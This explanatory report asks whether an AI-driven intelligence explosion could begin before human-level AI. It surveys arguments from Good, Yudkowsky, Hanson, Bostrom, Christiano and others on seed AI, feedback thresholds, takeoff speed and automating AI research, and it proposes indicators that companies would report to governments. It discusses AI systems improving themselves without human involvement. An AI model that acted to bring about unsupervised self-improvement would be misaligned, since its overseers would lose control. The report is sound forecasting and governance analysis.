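# Can an intelligence explosion begin before people have built human-level AI?

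## Two orders of events, and the terms used to describe them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, that fits years of advances into months or less. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is an AI system about as capable as a skilled person across nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the subject usually describe an order in which people build AGI first, and the AGI then sets off the explosion by building more capable AI systems. But the explosion could also begin before AGI exists.

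In one imaginary laboratory, a few thousand researchers improve their models year after year until they have a system that can do nearly any intellectual job a skilled person can do. They then set copies of it to work on AI research, and progress may or may not accelerate sharply. In a second laboratory, the researchers never build such a system on their own. Their systems write code and run experiments well but would make poor lawyers, managers or teachers. The researchers use them for AI research anyway. The research speeds up and yields better systems, which speed it up again, and a human-level system appears partway through the acceleration.

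A laboratory takes the direct route if it reaches human-level AI through its own research and scaling (training bigger systems with more computing power), before AI's help has radically accelerated progress. It takes the feedback-first route if AI that is still below human level overall sets off the acceleration, which then produces human-level AI. The order affects how much warning anyone would get. People can watch for human-level AI as a milestone before any explosion only if the laboratory takes the direct route. On the feedback-first route, the acceleration begins with systems that few would call human-level, so a government that waited for human-level AI would respond late.

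### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long, and to a 1959 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes explicit what Good left implicit, that the process repeats. One system creates a second, the second creates a third, and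 each is better at AI research than the system that created it.

Good's account follows the direct route. His argument starts from a machine already far more intelligent than people, and he did not claim that a runaway would begin before then. He expected the best intellectual work of the preceding years to come from people and machines in close partnership, and he thought that by about 1980 their feats might attract large grants. He also thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money, so human-level AI would be only a brief stage.

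Good's argument is that an ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient to cause an intelligence explosion. It does not show that such a machine is necessary, and it relies on only one of the many abilities in his definition, the ability to design machines. The reasoning would also hold for a machine that far surpassed people at designing machines but was bad at diplomacy and poetry. Such a machine may not be possible, since designing AI may require most of the abilities people have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, bet that it does not when he proposed a "seed AI", a program designed to gain most of its intelligence by improving itself. Good's argument also does not address a weaker possibility, that machines could start the acceleration by helping researchers enough, without first surpassing them at AI design.

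### How people make an AI system

Saying that people build AI "by hand" could mislead, because nobody writes down what a modern system knows. The core of the system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers or more. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then turns this predictor into something useful. Developers give the model expert demonstrations to imitate and problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, where it learns from whether its own attempts succeed. The whole process uses compute, the computing power that goes into training AI, running it and testing research ideas. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,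 2026), large training runs can take three months or more, so researchers try out ideas in smaller experiments first and extrapolate.

People choose the design of the network, the data, what training should reward and which experiment to run next, and the network learns through training. An AI system made "by hand" is one for which people made those choices. Good foresaw roughly this division of labour between people and training. He imagined an artificial neural net that learns from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, while its makers find the right parameters and design by trial and error.

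Self-improvement, in the sense that matters here, begins when AI takes over some of the choosing or the work that goes with it, so a model's learning during training does not yet count. One borderline case arises when a model writes practice material for training its successor. The AI supplies something people used to supply, but people still decide to use it.

### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

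AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It is partially automated when AI does some of the tasks without human labour, and fully automated when AI does all of them. Partial automation covers a wide range. Ord's first example is from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. His other examples are a more efficient way of multiplying matrices (2022), AI-written code for new AI systems, and experiments that AI runs to improve AI step by step. At the far end of the range, people might only approve the next project.

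Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn help more. Ord uses the term very broadly. It applies whether people do almost all of the work or none, and whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether capabilities explode, progress only speeds up by some multiple, or the gains fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but that doesn't imply that an explosion will follow. Other writers reserve similar terms for the extreme case. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call a system "Recursive AI" only if it can conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle independently and produce markedly more advanced successors without human input.

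An intelligence explosion requires much more than a working feedback loop. Chan and colleagues contrast it with the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. They are most concerned about an explosion driven by better software alone, which would not have to wait for new chips, and they treat self-sustaining acceleration as a precondition for it. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Without that condition the term would be too broad, because a company can also speed up its research by hiring more people and buying more chips.

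### Four ways it could go

On the direct route, AGI comes first and an explosion may follow. Good described the same order, but his explosion starts from a machine more capable than AGI. On the feedback-first route, the explosion comes first and AGI is one of its products.

People might also build AGI, or even superhuman AI, without ever setting off an explosion. The difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the AI workforce, and Chan and colleagues grant that progress would then fade even if every task were automated. Governments or companies might also hold the process back. AI's help could still matter without an explosion, since research could run at twice its old pace for decades.

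The remaining possibility is a mixture, in which AI's share of the work rises gradually and the pace of research rises with it, so no single event marks the start of an explosion. The order of events then depends on how far away AGI is and how quickly research speeds up. As an invented example, AGI might be ten years away at the pace people could keep up unaided. If AI's help doubles that pace and holds it there, AGI arrives in five years without an intelligence explosion. If instead each year's worth of progress takes a quarter less time than the one before, the first takes twelve months, the second nine, and the tenth about four weeks. AGI then arrives after three years and nine months, and an explosion begins before it, since the last five years' worth of progress takes under nine months.

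If the feedback loop is the same but AGI is only three years away at the unaided pace, AGI arrives after two years and four months, when research is running at roughly double its old speed, and the explosion comes afterwards. So evidence on how strongly AI speeds up research is not enough to determine which comes first. We also need to know how much research remains before AGI.

### How the answer depends on the meaning of AGI

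Definitions of AGI have always differed a good deal. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the literature contains dozens of related but non-equivalent definitions of intelligence and AGI combined.

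Whether a system that can do all of AI R&D but is mediocre at much else counts as AGI depends on the definition. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines the "AGI" level of its scale as sustained, autonomous self-improvement. The system very likely meets that standard, so under this definition full automation of AI research could hardly come before AGI, regardless of how AI actually develops. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Caporal quotes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The system falls short of that definition because AI research is only a small part of such work.

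An AI system that automated AI research could also fall short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. They require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score ten abilities, worth ten points each, with tests adapted from human psychology. Keeping a musical beat is worth one of the hundred points, so on a strict reading, a machine that could do all AI research and lacked only a sense of rhythm would miss AGI by one point. The same scoring also exposes serious gaps, such as an inability to store new memories. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile of ten faculties, including social cognition, to a single total, and they compare each faculty with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An automated researcher could excel at research and still fall below the sample's median on one or more faculties.

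Conversely, a machine that only matched most well-educated adults might not be able to do frontier AI research, since most of them could not do it either. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore allow that strategically important kinds of AI, including Recursive AI, can arrive before or after AGI. Other definitions set a higher bar. In Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it, a "Competent" system must perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and an "Expert" system at the 90th.

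People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and he has named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* does give a test, which is whether an AI can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers, and it rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there.

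If Brockman is right, AGI came first, because the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. If Hassabis is right, either could still come first. The two men could disagree about this and still agree on everything that GPT-6 Astra can and cannot do.

This report defines human-level AI as matching a skilled person's ability across nearly all intellectual work, which is a fairly demanding definition. A system could automate all of AI R&D without meeting it, so an explosion can more easily count as starting before human-level AI than it could under a looser definition. The choice of definition matters much less if partial automation is enough to start an explosion, because a system that still needs people for part of AI research and is weak in many other fields falls short of human level on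 any of the definitions above.

### What would tell the routes apart

Telling which route the world is on would require tracking three things together: how broad the best systems' abilities are, how much of AI research they do, and how fast AI progresses after adjusting for growth in staff and compute. If progress becomes several times faster with staff and chips roughly constant, and the systems doing most of the research still fail broad tests of human-level ability, the world is on the feedback-first route. If a system passes those tests while progress is still about as fast as growth in researchers and chips would explain, people have reached AGI by the direct route, and an explosion may or may not follow. If AI does nearly all the research but progress settles at a modest multiple of its old pace, there is no explosion, so the question of which came first doesn't arise. In a mixed case,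 all three measures rise gradually and the answer depends on where the thresholds are set, which is a reason to set them before the data come in.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report two indicators of this kind to governments and auditors: the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems, and the pace of progress, for instance in algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute developers need for the same result). They concede that nobody has yet devised a precise test for an intelligence explosion. Much of the evidence would also exist only inside the companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else sees them.

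## Arguments over whether self-improvement can begin below human level

Good's argument doesn't specify how much general ability a machine needs before it can design better machines than people can. Writers on AI disagreed about this long before any AI system could write useful code. Some thought it would take surprisingly little general ability, and others thought it would take more than the average person has.

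### Seed AI and a talent for programming

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) assumed that people would reach smarter-than-human intelligence by building a seed AI, which would then improve itself. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described how programmers could do this. They would first build a complete but feeble mind out of primitive parts. Once it had any useful intelligence, they would use it to improve its own components, starting with small ones for which they could give it a clear measure of success.

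He thought such a system might become a strong programmer early because people are such weak ones. Humans evolved in an environment where nothing resembled programming, so he compared a human programmer to a painter who lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes see, and who draws one dot at a time. Programmers could give an AI the sense that people lack, a "codic modality" that perceives the structure of code as directly as people perceive shapes. An AI with that sense "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" before it beats people at programming.

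Speed and immunity to boredom would also help an AI below human level improve itself. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, already outdo people at most low-level optimisation. An expert can still beat a compiler on a short stretch of code, but wouldn't spend that effort on every line.

Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of feedback from the growth of human culture. Knowledge makes it easier for people to acquire more knowledge, but their brains stay much the same, whereas a seed AI's discoveries would improve the AI itself. He thought the AI would start out very weak, so he did not conclude that growth would be fast immediately. At first the AI would do no more than a compiler does. It would then improve a handful of components without noticeably speeding up the project. Later it would take over a good part of the work, but progress would still depend on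 the programmers' creativity before it finally matched them and pulled ahead.

This timetable is more cautious than the passage about programming. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected it to have strong effects only in a system that already had considerable general intelligence, and people would have to build that system. He therefore placed the start of the runaway somewhere below human level but well above the level of a narrow program. He later revised much of this view, and in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he said that many of his opinions had changed since 2002.

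The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* argues against the codic modality. It concedes that much low-level programming is bookkeeping, which computers do well. But it says the hard part of programming is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject matter, and it sees no reason to expect machines to have an advantage there. It calls programming "AI-complete", meaning roughly that a machine able to program would have to be able to do everything else as well. It argues that to improve its own code significantly, an AI would have to outdo a whole sector of very clever people, each of whom had spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques involved.

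The systems that learned to write code fit neither account well. They have no special sense for code. As the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2022, they learn to program in styles and with tools much like those people use. They also gained their programming skill along with a broad command of language, which fits the Foresight article's account better than Yudkowsky's. But they became useful programmers while they were still poor at many other things, which should not happen if programming requires everything else. Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about the mechanism, but programming ability did arrive early.

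### When each improvement leads to more than one

A talent for programming would start a feedback loop, but the loop could still die out. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), uses a number, k, to describe when the loop would keep going. Suppose an AI makes one improvement to itself, which allows it to make k further improvements, each of which allows k more. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.5, the AI stops after two improvements in all, and if k is 0.9, it stops after ten. But if k is 1.1, the total has no limit. The tenth round after the first improvement brings between two and three new improvements, and the hundredth brings almost 14,000.

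One argument compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a critical point and runs away above it. Christiano has described this argument but does not accept it. In his account, early systems can improve some parts of their own design. They make quick progress until the gains shrink, because only people can improve the remaining parts. Eventually a system can improve enough of itself that the gains grow, and progress then accelerates without further human effort. One innovation could be enough to push a system past this threshold. The system would not need to be at human level when this happens, which makes this the most direct argument that an intelligence explosion could begin before human-level AI.

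The measure k counts improvements but not the time they take. A participant in the same 2022 discussion objected that even very weak systems can have k above 1, so the interesting question is how long each improvement takes. At a k of 1.1, the number of new improvements doubles about every seven rounds, which is seven years if a round lasts a year and a week if it lasts a day. There is also no reason for k to stay constant as the easy improvements run out, which is why researchers using growth models look at whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

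The economist Robin Hanson thought history was evidence against such loops. In his late-2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in their book, he imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools by using the tools themselves, in private, until it can take over most of the world's industries. He said the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

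Hanson concluded that effective tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that the important variable was how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs, and thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. His reply is fair, since better software left Engelbart's researchers with the same brains. But Hanson's point about small insights still holds, because an AI would need them too.

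The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead places the threshold at "crossover", the point after which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions", as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* quotes him. In his book *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). Before crossover, that effort comes mostly from people and grows as they hire and spend more, whereas afterwards it grows with the system's own ability.

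The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its working time, so it makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster. Doubling the pace would take roughly 1,400 such improvements. If Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees did, a 10% improvement across all of them would speed up the next one by almost 10%, and the pace would double after about seven such improvements.

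In Bostrom's model, machine intelligence passes the human level before it reaches crossover, though people often cite crossover as support for an early start. The concept itself doesn't require this order. A system that did most of the work of improving itself would have reached crossover below human level if it still failed at law or management. In a comment on the guide, one reader argued for this possibility, writing that the first good optimiser of algorithms need not be a full mind that acts in the real world, because it could be run on its own source code as a purely abstract task.

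Another comment under the guide questioned Bostrom's expectation that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the internet or by moving onto more hardware. The commenter asked why its makers would not have already used those resources to reach human level. Developers now train systems on much of the internet and on enormous numbers of chips, long before anyone agrees that the result is AGI. Those one-time gains have therefore come on the way to human level, leaving less of an explosion for later.

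### Eurisko and the "bootstrap fallacy"

Programmers built self-improving programs in the twentieth century, and the most often mentioned is Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It used heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and could take them apart and change them. This let it alter its own method as it ran, which an ordinary search program can't do. According to Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, Eurisko and another of Lenat's programs, AM, came closest to the kind of learning that AI researchers had wanted since the field's founding conference in 1956. Yudkowsky credited them with "significant and unprecedented results", though he added that the results were controversial and that accounts of them may have been mildly exaggerated.

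The two programs then stopped making progress, and Lenat co-wrote a paper in 1983 on why this happened after they had appeared to work well. Hall describes the obstacle as a ceiling that search places on complexity. Each discovery becomes material for further discoveries, which enlarges the space the program has to search next. For example, a program with ten rules has 45 pairs of rules to try combining, and one with a hundred rules has 4,950. For combinations of three, the number rises from 120 to 161,700. Unless the program gets better at guessing which combinations are worth trying, each new discovery takes more searching than the last. In the chain-reaction picture, k starts above 1 and then falls below it.

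In 2002, Yudkowsky described an early stage of self-improvement at which a program works like a classical search and needs exponentially more computing power for each further step of the same size. A defender of seed AI can therefore say that Eurisko stalled at this stage because it was not intelligent enough. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any program that stalls then counts as not yet intelligent enough.

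Eurisko is also only one program, and it ran on the computers of its day. Yudkowsky found it strange that hardly anyone reused its design, and guessed that the source code not being open and the system being too complex to rebuild quickly were the reasons. So nobody found out how far the same idea would have gone with a thousand times the computing power. Modern self-improving programs usually have a language model propose the changes, which is a much better source of guesses than Eurisko had.

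After decades of such failures, many researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall reviewed the arguments on both sides and asked whether anything has "universality", his term for the level of ability at which a program could go on improving itself indefinitely.

On the sceptical side, he noted that no known animal improves itself in an accelerating loop. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI however long they work on it, and people don't improve themselves that way either. Every learning program up to then had also stalled. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. To learn quickly, a system has to favour some kinds of answer from the outset, and the more strongly it does so, the narrower the range of things it can learn.

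Those on the other side point to evolution, which faced Eurisko's problem on a far larger scale. Its search space also grew with every structure it produced, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. It went on to produce whales and people, so some way of keeping the search manageable must exist. Hall found the example of science most persuasive. An individual scientist forgets, ages and gets stuck in a set of ideas, but the scientific community keeps replacing its basic ideas and shows no sign of an upper limit. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

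Hall rejected the bootstrap fallacy but still set a stricter condition than AGI. He suspected that the average individual mind falls just short of universality. In his view, unlimited feedback would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. A sped-up AI of average intelligence might only get a lot of work done.

Hall's condition is about feedback that needs no people. The scientific community already has the right abilities, and AI systems could speed it up by working inside it, a possibility Hall doesn't discuss. He also predicted, wrongly, that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was extrapolating from automatic programming, which was one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007. By 2023, AI researchers were giving coding tasks to language models that nobody would have trusted with a secretary's whole job.

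### Does the system have to understand its own design?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), AGI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that an intelligence explosion is likely, but only after AGI. Their "one absolute prerequisite" is an AGI clever enough to understand its own design. A system that met only the minimum standard for AGI would not be enough. They give the example of a general household servant, which might have broad human abilities and still be no use in an AGI laboratory. If only such systems were available, growth would continue as usual, because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit the rate of progress.

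Loosemore and Goertzel then dated the start of the explosion to the day when a sufficiently well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". They excluded the build-up before that day, though they said that others might use the term differently. Their conclusion therefore follows partly from their definition. They were willing to call even a century-long climb to a thousand times human intelligence an explosion of sorts. But under their definition, a five-year acceleration that began with half-competent AI assistants would not have counted, whatever it led to.

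Goertzel argued more bluntly, in an online comment aimed at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, that the first human-level AGIs would not massively increase their own intelligence because "they won't be smart enough to do that!" He considered the idea that a toddler-level AGI could do it an outlier view, and said he had never heard a convincing argument for it. Critics replied that the term "toddler-level" is misleading, because a machine that matches a toddler in some respects might far exceed adults in others, including its ability to work with code. They added that its source code would be much easier to read than a brain.

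That reply is weaker now in one respect, because most of what a modern AI system knows is stored in numbers adjusted during training, which no person can read as a design. But this weakens the prerequisite too, because people have improved such systems year after year without understanding them in that sense. Improving them requires the ability to do AI research, which consists of guessing at a better method, running an experiment and reading the result.

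Loosemore and Goertzel's most serious argument is that human researchers would be a bottleneck. As long as people have to do some essential part of the research, their pace limits overall progress, however fast AI does the rest. Anyone who argues that an intelligence explosion can start before human-level AI has to show either that AI can do every essential part of the research while falling short of human level elsewhere, or that the human share can become small enough that it no longer slows progress much.

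### The exchange of 2022

By 2022, large neural networks had changed what both camps were arguing about. That year, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, defended its earlier emphasis on recursive self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger explain that nothing in AI worked very well in 2003. It was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean AI and let it do the hard work of improving itself. Instead, researchers found comparatively brute-force methods that produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding.

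Soares therefore granted that people might "fumble their way to AGI", and that the system might do extraordinary things before it had improved itself much. He called this the big update of the previous decade. If the first AGI has a complicated, messy mind, it may master other sciences before it understands itself. He still found it entirely plausible that people would set the first general reasoners to work on their own architecture and get a big boost. Even that boost would come after general reasoning, so his concession moves the expected order of events considerably closer to the direct route.

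Christiano replied under the post that this missed the point. He asked why anyone would expect AI to be unusually good at improving AI. He argued that improving AI is one of many things people do, and that if AI were about equally good at all of them relative to people, it would overtake people at AI research at roughly the same time as at everything else. He expected its abilities to be uneven, however, and guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI R&D. He called this range a "made up 50% confidence interval".

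He also expected machines to take over AI research piece by piece, while people still added value in other parts of it. The acceleration would be continuous but rapid, taking years rather than decades. By the time AI had doubled the pace of AI R&D, he expected similar systems to be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. On this view, k passes 1 long before anything dramatic happens, and passing it has no special significance.

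Christiano's picture, which he called the boring one, seems compatible with the feedback-first route, even though it sounds like an argument against it. If AI becomes superhuman at AI R&D after 15% to 60% of other tasks, it is not yet superhuman at the remaining 40% to 85%. It might match people at some of those, so human-level AI by then is still possible. But a system in the middle of that range would probably fall short of a skilled person across a large part of intellectual work, while machines would already be doing most AI research. His picture is the mixed case, and it could easily count as feedback first under a demanding definition of AGI.

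Soares answered that his real disagreement with Christiano was not about recursive self-improvement. He expected sudden jumps because AI training could cross a threshold like the one that human ancestors crossed and chimpanzees did not. Natural selection pushed human ancestors past that threshold, and human abilities then grew rapidly without any redesign of the brain. He said the threshold for self-improvement might come first in a very clean design, but the field was not heading towards clean designs. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had previously conflated the two kinds of threshold.

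People also disagreed about what MIRI had predicted. Soares said the organisation had discussed recursive self-improvement mainly to rebut people who thought that AI could never greatly exceed human ability, or that growth after AGI would continue as before. He said seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess but was not the reason MIRI discussed recursive self-improvement so much. A commenter objected that this account left out something important, which was that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. In about 2006, the institute sought funding on its website for a long-term project to create one. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team of programmers in a basement creating an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself", after which "you get an intelligence explosion".

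The documents support the commenter's account of what the institute intended, but they do not show that it expected a narrow program to set off the explosion. The website promised a system with "true general cognition", and Yudkowsky's 2002 paper made general intelligence a condition for strong self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing from the institute, put the explosion shortly after human-level AI. So the best-known believers in a sudden start were often describing an explosion that begins with a clever and fairly general machine, which is close to the direct route.

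### A start with no sharp edge

Christiano had been arguing for a gradual course since at least his essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). The essay mainly argues that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, so the change would start earlier and with a weaker machine. This earlier start explains the essay's heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", which Yudkowsky and Christiano later went over line by line.

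In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is under 3% a year. Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, would be faster than anything in economic history. He imagined that everything would already be "going crazy" by the time anyone built powerful AGI, while many of his opponents imagined a fairly normal world in which one group was about to pull ahead.

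*AIs accelerating AI research*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, applies the same reasoning to AI research. It argues that AI will take over the work gradually, rather than in the single switch usually described, from people doing all the research to a superintelligence doing all of it. Researchers were already giving GPT-4 and similar models small jobs such as writing code and finding bugs, and one researcher put off coding when ChatGPT went down for six hours. This help makes the next model a little easier to build. That model can do harder tasks, so researchers delegate more to it, and the model after that benefits more.

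If the process continues for enough rounds without meeting a fundamental obstacle, AI ends up doing all the work, and no one can identify the round in which the explosion began. According to the post, progress might already be vastly faster before superintelligence arrives, but the post doesn't address whether that would also be before human-level AI. Its evidence for the loop was anecdotal. A researcher's decision to postpone a task for six hours shows a preference for working with the tool, but not how much sooner the next model appeared.

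In the 2022 discussion, Christiano expected the loop to build up smoothly, with AI developing new network designs slightly faster than people do before it develops them radically faster. One commenter objected that language models improve steadily on average, but particular abilities appear abruptly. One model might produce no useful research ideas and the next might produce five or more. Christiano's expectation is plausible for a field with many competing teams, each releasing a new model every few months. It would be wrong if nearly every research task needed one particular ability and that ability arrived all at once.

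The most general evidence comes from other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A leap in chess programs in 2007, for example, equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps larger than ten years in any technology, and none of the arguments it examined convinced it that AGI would be an exception.

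AI Impacts treats an intelligence explosion separately from a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, even if the whole came to look sudden. It notes that people usually imagine the feedback loop beginning once AI reaches human level at some tasks, such as AI development, and that this "may be well before it is recognized as human-level in general". The usual argument therefore already allows for self-improvement to begin before AI reaches human level in general. AI Impacts doubts the strength of the loop, however, because positive feedback is common but hardly ever becomes fast and lasting enough to dominate. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore needs a specific reason or a quantitative model.

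The sample is a reasonable starting point, but it is better evidence about sudden jumps in progress than about self-improvement loops, because the technologies in it did not do research. A better aeroplane, for example, could not take over the design of the next one.

### Is AI research easier to automate than other work?

Most of these disputes are over whether machines will take over AI R&D before or after most other human work. If they take it over early, an intelligence explosion can start while AI is still poor at most other jobs, but if AI R&D is among the last work they take over, AI will be close to human level before it can improve itself without people.

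Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research will be automated early. The work is digital, so a system can do it without a body or a licence to practise. Many of its results are measurable, and developers can train a model on tasks where a computer can check the outcome. It is also well funded, by companies that have an obvious reason to automate their most expensive staff first. These reasons explain why programming was automated so early without assuming that AI has a special sense for code, so they fix the weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument.

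The features that make the engineering in AI research easy to automate are partly missing from the choice of research direction. A program either passes its tests or fails, and an AI system can make thousands of attempts in an hour. But it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth a year's work, and the experiment that would settle it can use a large share of a company's chips. There are also far fewer such judgements to learn from, and people disagree about which ones were good.

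The opposing view is that research draws on nearly every intellectual ability. According to Hall, the computer scientist Lou Steinberg thought automatic programming withered because understanding a specification much simpler than the program it describes takes any sort of knowledge about the world. The same holds for an instruction like "make the model more useful to accountants". A participant in the 2022 exchange who shared Soares's expectation of thresholds argued that people did not evolve separate mental organs for astrophysics, economics and topology, yet the same brains managed all of them within a few centuries. The participant concluded that a machine that could do one science as well as people can would be able to do the others, and would have been extremely surprised by a general-purpose AI astrophysicist that could not also become a biochemist.

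That argument gives strong reason to doubt that a machine could match the best AI researchers yet be hopeless at chemistry. It gives weaker reason to think that AGI must come first, because human-level AI in the demanding sense also covers the work of negotiators, teachers and managers, and a talent for science does not guarantee a talent for those. The argument also depends on machines acquiring abilities as people do. Evolution could not train our ancestors on topology problems, but a company can train a model on millions of programming problems and get a system whose skills are much more uneven than any person's.

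AI's progress in programming supports Chan and colleagues. It also makes it hard to argue that AI R&D as a whole will be automated very late, since so much of the work is programming. It is much weaker evidence about research judgement, because developers can check code automatically but have no equivalent way to check judgement. If judgement is among the last things machines learn, people will still be choosing the experiments when AI does most of the other work. An explosion could then begin below human level only if partial automation is enough to start it.

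## How far human-led engineering has brought AI towards human level

Whether AI takes over AI research early or late matters less if people build human-level AI first. They have already made a lot of progress towards it by training larger models on more compute and continually improving the training, a method that doesn't depend on a feedback loop.

### The prediction of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known argument that this method would reach AGI. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The compute used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were worth roughly another threefold. He multiplied the two to estimate the growth in "effective compute". He also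 expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a chatbot tools or letting it reason step by step before it answers.

He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He expected about 100,000 times more effective compute to produce another jump of that size by the end of 2027. Together, the two trends give about a 10,000-fold increase over four years, so his figure requires growth in spending on chips or progress in algorithms to be much faster than the trends. He admitted that the comparison with schoolchildren was flawed, since GPT-4 was much better than a good student at some tasks and couldn't do others at all.

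In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the intelligence explosion comes after human-level AI. Companies run AI equivalent to perhaps 100 million human researchers, which makes a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner expected only a modest acceleration before then. If AI does 70% of a job, he argued, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, so even "really good copilots" would speed up algorithmic progress relatively little. He thought a first version of the automated researcher might exist in 2026 or 2027, with full automation and a tenfold acceleration by 2028.

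This is the direct route, but Aschenbrenner's AGI mainly has to be good at AI research, and he wrote that automating that research is enough to start the feedback. If the first such system were still below human level in other work, the explosion he described would follow the feedback-first route.

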